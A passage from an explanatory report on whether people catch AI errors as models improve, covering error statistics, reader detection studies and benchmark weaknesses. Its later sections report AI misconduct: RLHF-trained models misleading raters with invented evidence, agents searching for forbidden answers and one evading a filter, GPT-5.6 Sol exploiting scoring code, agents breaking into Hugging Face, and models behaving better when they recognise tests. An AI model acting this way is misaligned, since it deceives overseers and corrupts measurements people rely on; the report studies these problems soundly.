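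The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a simple mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

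Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. Suppose an upgrade cuts bias² from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the new model is more accurate and more consistent. The finding is about the kind of error that remains, so it isn't evidence that better models make more errors.

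Inconsistent errors are also the easiest to reduce by repetition. Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed with up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. If bias² is 2 and variance is 8, averaging eight attempts cuts the total error from 10 to 3. Repetition can also expose guesses. The three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday can't all be right, so a user who asked three times would know not to trust the model's answer. However, repetition doesn't expose the error if a model gives the same wrong date every time. And an agent that acts in the real world often can't average several attempts, because its first attempt has already changed something.

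Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where there was a clear right answer, so their results may not carry over to open-ended work. They tested models from the summer of 2025. They also suggested explanations for the rise in incoherence but didn't test those explanations.

The study by Rabanser and colleagues extends to models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changes in conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, which here means how often and how badly an agent breaks the rules of its task. They ran each agent five times on every task in GAIA and each of the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier audit had found free of mistakes. They switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words where they could.

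Even so, agents running on every model, including the newest, often succeeded on one run and failed on another. This matters for daily use, because an agent with a 90% chance of completing a job each day has only a 59% chance of completing it five days in a row. Most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the same request. The newest models were safer, breaking far fewer of the customer-service rules than older ones did. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

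Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the small models' advantage may also come from tasks they always fail, which count as consistent. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. One explanation they offer is that the customer service tasks in τ-bench are more structured. If so, companies could make agents more reliable by giving them narrower jobs, but they would give up some of what the newer models can do.

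### Harder assignments

People tend to give better models harder work, which can keep the error rate they experience level even though the model has improved on every task. In the document study, GPT-5.1 preserved 60.5% of the content of the standard documents, which were 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, over 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%. On documents of about 10,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 preserved 59.9%. A user who upgraded and also moved to documents two or three times as long would have seen about the same share of content damaged as before. The two sets of documents were different, so the match is only approximate. But length had a strong effect in the separate test of document size, where GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content of the shortest documents, which were about 1,000 tokens long.

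This could explain why benchmark results and users' complaints seem to conflict. A benchmark's tasks stay fixed, so its scores show the improvement. Users judge a tool by their latest work, and may forget that they wouldn't have given that work to last year's model.

Harder tasks could plausibly keep real error rates level as models improve, but there is little evidence that they do. Hägele and colleagues expect more capable systems to take on longer and harder tasks, though they don't measure whether this happens. A study would have to follow the same users through several generations of models and record how hard their tasks were and how often the results were wrong. Without such data, nobody can say whether harder work cancels most of the improvement or only a small part of it.

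A level error rate would also not mean that progress had stopped, because users would be getting work done that the old model would have failed at more often or never been given. Many jobs also don't get harder as models improve. A company that uses a model to read delivery addresses will have the same task next year, so it will get the full benefit of a lower error rate.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should have to be more reliable the more independently they act. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect without review. Its usefulness as an assistant therefore depends on whether the reviewer can find the failures, which gets harder if the work is beyond what the reviewer could have done alone.

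## Whether people can see the errors of better models

If premise three is right, the catch rate, c, should fall as models improve, meaning that people find a smaller share of the remaining errors. A direct test would be to give similar readers the same questions, answered by an old model and a new one, and count how many of each model's errors they find. Few researchers have done this. Most have studied one possible cause of a falling catch rate at a time. Wrong answers may look more convincing, the work may be too difficult for the person checking it, or errors may become so rare that people stop expecting them.

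The experiments also measure different reactions. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, separate scepticism, verification and reliance, which they say researchers often conflate. A patient may doubt a chatbot's advice, check it elsewhere, and then follow it or not. The catch rate depends on whether people doubt and check the advice, so a study that asks only how much they trust a chatbot is weak evidence about how many errors they catch.

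### Wrong answers that look right

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rate an eloquent AI system that gives wrong information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers, according to the university's research web page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

Some people presumably noticed the errors, though the ratings don't show how often. The two systems differ in both style and accuracy, so if eloquence raises ratings at all, equal ratings imply that the errors lowered them by about the same amount. The result suggests that good style can make up for bad content in a user's overall judgement, which matters to anyone who chooses a chatbot by how good it seems.

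A chatty manner has a similar effect on trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less people held the usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar attributes this to conversational replies seeming tailored to the user's question.

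*Critical or Compliant?* comes closer to measuring a catch rate, because its researchers asked people directly whether they saw an error. They took 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and had an AI model explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some explanations intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Each of the 800 participants saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system.

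| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some of the correct error reports were probably guesses, since one participant in six reported an error where there was none. If people who noticed no error still reported one at that rate, participants noticed about 28% of the omissions, 63% of the contradictions and 60% of the inventions.

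Average trust was 1.99 among people who noticed a flaw and 3.12 among those who missed it. The second figure is almost the same as for the flawless explanations. So the main problem in this experiment was that people didn't see the errors, rather than that they saw them and didn't care.

Confident wording made participants less likely to report errors. When the researchers added phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 50.4% when the wording was hedged with "might" and "perhaps". These averages must include explanations without flaws, because the overall figure for flawed ones was 58%, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that people also missed more real flaws.

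Omissions were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined explanations that six models had written themselves. Readers could therefore catch a smaller share of flaws without getting worse at spotting any one type. This could happen if a newer model contradicted itself less and invented less but still left things out. At the detection rates in the table, readers would catch 58% of flaws if the three types were equally common, but only 45% if four in five were omissions.

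Moral judgement is an extreme case because there is no answer to look up. The researchers also concede that some participants may have thought the missing steps too obvious to mention. Because the researchers inserted the flaws themselves, the experiment can't show whether newer models' flaws are harder to see, only which flaws are hard to see when everything else is the same.

Greater fluency probably won't keep lowering the share of errors people catch for long, either. Between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, wrong answers stopped looking like gibberish, so readers lost an easy warning sign, but they can't lose it again. Developers can still make a model sound warmer or more confident, but these are style choices that they could reverse without making the model less capable.

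### Questions too hard for the reader

Difficulty is a more lasting problem, because there is no obvious limit to how far a model's work can exceed its user's knowledge. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the openly available LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models did additions and anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and rearranged information such as lists and timetables. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage of people who would fail it, and used 15 natural wordings for each type of task.

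The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, an excuse or a reply that doesn't address the question. Bigger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but they also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the catch rate. An old model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The new model is twice as good by the usual measure. But 50 of the old model's 70 failures were obvious to anyone because the model gave no answer, compared with only 5 of the new model's 40.

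Zhou and colleagues also had people judge the models' outputs, and counted how often they accepted a wrong answer. People frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. But even on the easiest questions in every kind of task, the models made errors and people missed some of them. Difficulty was a poor guide to where errors would be. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The paper gives the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", an error that someone checking only hard sums would miss.

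This is good evidence that people catch fewer errors on harder questions, but weaker evidence that they catch fewer errors from newer models, because the finding about overlooked errors concerns question difficulty, not model age. The trend away from declining to answer may also have reversed. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the newer of two small models declined to answer far more often than the older one. When a model declines to answer, the user doesn't have to judge whether an answer is correct.

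### Training that rewards approval

Training can also make wrong answers harder to recognise, even when the questions are no harder. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly.

Let a be the share of correct answers that raters approve. The share of all answers that they approve is then

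approval = (1 − r) × a + r × (1 − c),

where r is the error rate and c is the raters' catch rate. The first term comes from correct answers. The second, r × (1 − c), is the share of outputs with an undetected error, which is U/N in the formula for undetected errors. Training on approval therefore rewards a model for every error that its raters miss.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and catch 60% of its wrong ones. They then approve 65% of its answers overall (45% that are correct and 20% that are wrong). Approval rises to 75% if the model gets 70% of its answers right. It also rises to 75%, with no gain in accuracy, if the wrong answers become so convincing that raters catch only 40% of them. If the questions are too hard for the model, it can raise approval only in the second way. Training strengthens whatever earns approval, so this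 can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having a concept of deception.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice, using two kinds of task. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare them with what people approved.

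For the reading task, the researchers ran the training with two different rewards. One was trained on judgments from people who had evaluated answers to such questions with no time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There weren't enough human ratings of programs, so the researchers watched how their evaluators tested programs and designed the reward to match. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. A correct program had to pass all the tests, about 34 on average.

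Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer. All had experience of reading and answering questions, and many were teachers, writers or editors. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program, and could run them. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgements.

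| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, and the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had chosen between the two answers by coin toss. They were also more often confident when approving a wrong answer.

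The evaluators' comments give some idea of how this happened. On the reading task, the trained models quoted selectively, made up evidence, or argued consistently for something false. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but were still wrong. This fits Bowkis and colleagues' warning about training on human approval.

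However, the conditions favoured this result. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). The evaluators had three minutes, so they depended heavily on the model's own argument. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for little more than passing simple tests, so it isn't surprising that it learned to do that. Wen and colleagues defend this reward by pointing out that it matched their evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

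The models were also small, with seven billion parameters, and may have had little room to become more accurate. A stronger model could get more approval by being right. As r falls, less reward is available for undetected errors, because the model gives fewer wrong answers. Companies also now do much of their training on coding and maths, where a program scores the answer and persuasive writing doesn't raise the score. Wen and colleagues have shown that ordinary approval training can lower the catch rate, but their experiment can't show whether it has done so in the chatbots people use today.

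A later experiment suggests that training models to be pleasant can also make them less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) reports that chatbots trained to be warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs, and accuracy dropped most when users said they were sad. These figures don't measure how often people noticed the errors, but people have little reason to check an answer that repeats their own mistaken belief.

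### Rare errors and trusted tools

The catch rate can also fall because r has fallen. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect in visual search, the kind of work that airport screeners and radiologists do. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner and to need clearer evidence before they report something.

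When targets are rarer, people miss a larger share of them but still miss fewer in total. In a thousand pictures, a 7% miss rate leaves 35 of 500 targets undetected, while a 30% miss rate leaves only 3 of ten undetected. If people read AI output as they search pictures, this low-prevalence effect would offset some of the benefit of a better model, but far from all of it.

It is uncertain whether people read that way, since they can't find a missing premise just by scanning the text. But there is good reason to expect something similar. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants reported errors in 58% of the flawed explanations, averaged over the three types, and in 15.5% of the flawless ones. The table applies those rates to a thousand outputs.

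| Outputs with an error | Justified suspicions | False alarms | Share of suspicions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 116 | 124 | 48% |
| 5% | 29 | 147 | 17% |
| 1% | 6 | 153 | 4% |

When a fifth of the outputs are wrong, following up a suspicion turns up an error about half the time. At an error rate of 1%, it does so about once in 27 attempts. A sensible, busy person will start to ignore weaker suspicions, including some that are correct.

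Automation bias differs from the low-prevalence effect, though the two would be hard to tell apart in daily life. In the low-prevalence effect, people still search for errors but rarely find any, whereas people with automation bias search less because they have come to rely on the machine, and they treat its output as a reason to believe the conclusion. A person can have automation bias towards a bad tool if they never learn that it is bad, but the low-prevalence effect occurs only when errors are rare or seem rare.

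In the reasoning-chain experiment, participants who trusted the system more were less likely to have reported an error, with a correlation of −0.45. This is some indirect evidence that trust makes people careless, but participants answered the question about errors before the one about trust, so noticing an error may have lowered their trust. The researchers do not claim that agreeing with a verdict causes people to pay less attention.

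Experiments of this kind can't really test automation bias or the low-prevalence effect, because each participant saw one explanation, had no history with the tool and had just read a question about errors. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without trouble is in a very different position. If reliance builds up over time, these experiments probably overstate how often people catch errors in everyday use. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months as they used a tool for their own work, and know which of its outputs were wrong.

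### Signs that stop working

People also learn to recognize machine-made text by cues that can go out of date. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes a study in which Sophie Körner of Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz and her colleagues asked 70 people and seven chatbots to write descriptions of themselves in German. Ten human judges could tell which authors were human about 83% of the time. They noticed that the chatbots' texts were longer, more analytical and more stilted. When the researchers matched the texts for length, the judges did worse, so they had partly been relying on length.

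Length and stiffness are easy to change. Researchers from Tilburg University and elsewhere had people and an AI system give relationship advice, then asked readers who had written each piece. Grefkens (2026), in *Een tekst van een mens herkennen?*, reports that the AI's texts were especially hard to recognise when it was told to write as humanly as possible. According to Omroep Brabant's *Onderzoek Tilburg University*, the system switched to simple, everyday words and added "haha" or "lol". When it was told to be more empathetic, readers took its texts for human less often.

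One sentence in the prompt is enough to remove a sign, so a sign can stop working even if the model doesn't change. The Mainz chatbots included Llama-3 and Phi-3, which were old by the time the study came out, so the 83% may be too high for current systems.

People can recognise that a machine wrote a text without recognising its mistakes, and an obviously artificial text can be entirely correct. But people may decide how carefully to check a text by where they think it came from, and an editor who mistakes an AI summary for a colleague's notes will look for the kinds of mistakes a colleague makes. Invented citations are a closer example of a sign of error that no longer works, since web search removes non-existent sources much more effectively than misdescribed ones, according to The Decoder.

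### Comparing one generation with the next

None of these experiments measured how many errors the same kind of reader caught when only the model generation changed. Wen and colleagues came closest by keeping the questions and the pool of evaluators the same. But they changed one stage of training rather than the model generation, and the small model they trained became no more accurate.

Even the direct test would be easy to misread, because a better model makes errors on different questions. Suppose readers always catch 80% of errors on easy questions and 40% on hard ones.

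| Model | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 40 | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| New | 5 | 30 | 16 | 19 | 46% |

The catch rate drops from 60% to 46% because the new model has stopped making most of the easy errors, although no individual error has become harder to see. Premise three is true here in that the remaining errors are harder to catch, but the user is still much better off, with 19 missed errors instead of 32. In the worrying version of premise three, readers would also miss more errors on the same question. To tell the two versions apart, researchers have to compare questions that both models got wrong. Wen and colleagues did this when they calculated how many wrong answers their evaluators approved, so their result is stronger than a fall in the catch rate alone would be.

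In the experiment, the share of wrong answers that people missed rose from 41% to 65%, or 1.6 times. By a rough estimate, a model whose errors were that much harder to spot would still produce fewer undetected errors if it made at least 40% fewer errors in total. The models in the experiment didn't, so their users would have been worse off. But on a fixed software task, the trend in METR's time horizons implies that a 20% failure rate falls to about 7% in a year. Someone who misses 41% of the failures at the start lets through errors in 8.2% of outputs. A year later, they would let through errors in about 7% even if they had stopped checking.

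That margin exists only while the task stays the same. If people use the better model for work that is harder for both it and them, its error rate may return to 20% while they catch a smaller share of the errors. If a reader then misses 65% of the errors, 13% of all the model's answers will contain an error the reader missed.

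## When tests stop revealing failures

The calculations so far have treated a model's error rate, r, as known. In practice, r comes from tests, which can miss errors just as readers can. One familiar reason is saturation, when models score near the maximum. A test can also still give different models different scores but no longer measure the skill its designers intended. People who rely on such a score will underestimate r and see less reason to check the model's work.

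### Answering without the picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to AI models with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other frontier models they tested described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions testers commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The paper calls such a description a mirage.

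When researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from brain scans, heart traces and skin photos that it had not been given, its answers tended towards disease. The diagnoses often included melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis based on no image.

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard benchmarks. Four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its score. Some of that is luck, because random guessing among five options scores 20%. If we count only the points above 20%, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of them.

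A model can answer questions about an image without seeing it because the questions contain clues. The text may describe a patient who is likely to have a particular disease, the question writers may have favoured certain answers, or the question may have been in the model's training data. To test how much such clues could help, the researchers trained a small text-only model on more than half a million practice questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On separate test questions, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because this model was trained specifically on this benchmark, its result shows that a model can top the test without X-rays, but not that the frontier models got their scores that way.

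Benchmark designers already try to remove questions that a model can answer without the image, often by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. But GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess than when asked as if the image were there, so this method misses many of those questions. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three-quarters of each benchmark they tested. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

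That is worse than random guessing, but it probably understates how well the models use images, because removing the questions whose wording points to the right answer leaves many whose wording points to a wrong one. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the same procedure lowered GPT-5.1's score only from 76% to 67% and didn't lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's at all. So the models do use images, at least on some subjects, but an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show how much.

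*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when an image is present, nobody can tell from the output alone whether the model relied on it. The answer may be correct even if the model ignored the image, in which case the reader has no error to catch until a patient's X-ray is atypical.

Developers can reduce the fault once they know about it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that extra training cut the rate at which ten base models answered without valid image evidence from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped describing blank images, but they still sometimes accepted a wrong image from the right field and began rejecting some valid ones. The benchmarks may be harder to fix. Asadi told Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, that every benchmark will become guessable in time, because its questions can end up in training data as soon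 as they are online.

### Looking up the answer

An agent with web access doesn't need clues if the answer itself is online. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, a study led from Princeton University, built a benchmark called SciConBench from Cochrane reviews, in which experts weigh all the research on a medical question. An agent receives the question, searches the web and writes a paragraph-long conclusion. AI models split the paragraph into single facts and compare them with the review. Precision measures how many of the agent's facts the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall is the share of the experts' facts that the agent covered. The overall score for an answer is

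F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high.

The researchers used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. But the reviews were on the web. Jung writes that the team noticed from the agents' logs that the agents were searching for the Cochrane reviews despite instructions not to. The team then built a "clean room", a filter that blocks Cochrane pages, anything with the review's title, and search results newer than the review.

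| Agent | No web access | Open web | Answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |

Every system scored lower when its web access was filtered. Web access raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.091 and filtering lowered it by 0.085, so nearly all the benefit of searching came from pages that the filter removes. The filter also blocked some legitimate evidence, but in a manual check of 150 search results and web pages, about 7% of what it blocked was harmless, so overblocking probably explains only a small part of the drop.

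Outside a test, a patient would want an agent to find the Cochrane review. The inflated score misleads people who ask a question that no review has answered yet, because the agent then has to weigh the studies itself. Even with access to the reviews, the best agent in the table scored 0.508, whereas submitting the experts' conclusions scores 0.95.

The filter needs regular updates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around it by using a memorised identifier to fetch a review from another database, and the researchers then blocked that route. Agents have also become better at the task itself. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, higher than any agent in the table.

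Answers found online don't always inflate a score by much. Anthropic improved its detection and found 11 more unintended solutions among Claude Opus 4.6's answers on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that browse the web. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Exploiting the scoring program

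In June 2026, METR could not produce a usable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same standard scaffold.

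The model's 50% horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | – |

A hypothetical example shows how one set of runs can produce such different results. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if we leave out the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

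METR's curve converts those success rates into horizons. A 50% rate gives a horizon of 40 hours. The log-odds of a 70% rate are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Dividing that by the slope of 0.41 calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 2.1 doublings, or a factor of 4.2. The horizon is therefore about 170 hours if cheating counts as success and a little under 10 hours if it counts as failure. Because the curve is so shallow, the choice of how to score four runs changes the horizon more than seventeenfold.

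None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting it as success measures the ability to pass by any means. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and it overestimates a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught all the cheating, since any it missed counted as success.

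METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so some of the difference between models may come from the test.

Agents can put a great deal of effort into working out how a test is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

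### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it does elsewhere, which can distort the result even if the questions contain no clues to the answers, the answers aren't online and the scoring program has no bugs.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks, and in only 2% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is

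0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%.

If a model's successor recognises four-fifths of the test tasks, the measured violation rate is 3.6%. The test shows a large improvement, although users still see violations in 10% of tasks.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a sharp rise in such recognition. They counted how often a model mentioned, in the reasoning it writes before answering, that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. Over one experimental run in o3's training, the share rose from 2% to 20.6%. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for the cause. They explain that the run trained the model's capabilities and included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the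 share stayed at zero.

Recognising that it was being tested affected a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn says that a model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers deleted passages about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such passages. But recognition doesn't always improve behaviour. In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model thought more and more about who might be checking its answers, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up about the same as at the start.

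The 20.6% covers only what the model wrote down, so a later fall is hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about grading or oversight dropped from 54.9% of samples at the end of the experimental run to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

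Newer measurements don't show a steady rise in how often models write about being tested or graded. Forkast reports that Apollo found mentions of alignment testing in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about grading increased during o3's training but was no more common in GPT-5.5 than at the end of that run.

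Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

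Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The models' answers also depended partly on which model had produced the record, which has nothing to do with whether it was a test. A model could also lie about what it recognises, which Li and colleagues didn't examine.

More realistic tests are one remedy, but they take longer to build. Hobbhahn's team had to rewrite a scenario about a successor to o4-mini because the model rejected the premise that such a successor could exist. He worries more that every remedy might only make models' awareness of being tested less visible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which makes it harder to monitor by reading that reasoning.

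### More faults or more searching

An obvious objection is that people found all these faults. Jung's team read the logs, METR examined suspicious runs, and Anthropic improved its detection and then lowered its own score. The list of known faults may be growing only because researchers are searching harder.

The number of faults that testers report is the number that occur multiplied by the share they notice. Suppose a fault occurs in 2% of runs and testers notice one case in ten, so they report two cases per thousand runs. If the fault becomes half as common but better tools let testers notice six cases in ten, reports triple to six per thousand runs.

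This reply is convincing for the missing images, because anyone could have run that test on older models, and OpenAI's own test had already shown o3 answering questions about deleted images. It is weaker where researchers applied the same method to successive models. The rise from 2% to 20.6% comes from the same tests at two points in one training run, so more searching can't explain it. METR's comparison of cheating rates is an intermediate case, because METR used the same scaffold but may have become better at spotting cheating.

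METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI noticed and reported incidents of its own, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. But METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Counting detected faults therefore can't establish whether a model is safe. METR says that telling real improvement from better evasion would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

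Outsiders depend more on developers as the faults get subtler. The Stanford and Princeton teams needed only the access any customer can buy, and so did Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR is also an outsider, but OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff worked inside OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the text. OpenAI and Apollo jointly found the rise to 20.6% in a model that OpenAI never released in that form, so nobody else could have measured it, and repeating the measurement would be difficult for anyone else.

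## Whether checking keeps pace with the models

Premise four, that checking doesn't improve fast enough to compensate, would be false if better models were also much better checkers. Some good evidence suggests they are. In an experiment published in October 2026, AI models found far more of the errors in medical papers than human reviewers had.

### Planted errors in clinical trials

The human results came from an older study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008). They had 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, assess three papers about clinical trials. The reviewers didn't know that the papers contained deliberate methodological errors, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

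Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues gave 15 language models the same papers that human reviewers had checked. None of the models had special training in judging medical research. The human reviewers had found 27% of the errors, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% and even the weakest model found more than half, according to a summary of the preprint on the Polish site GeekWeek.

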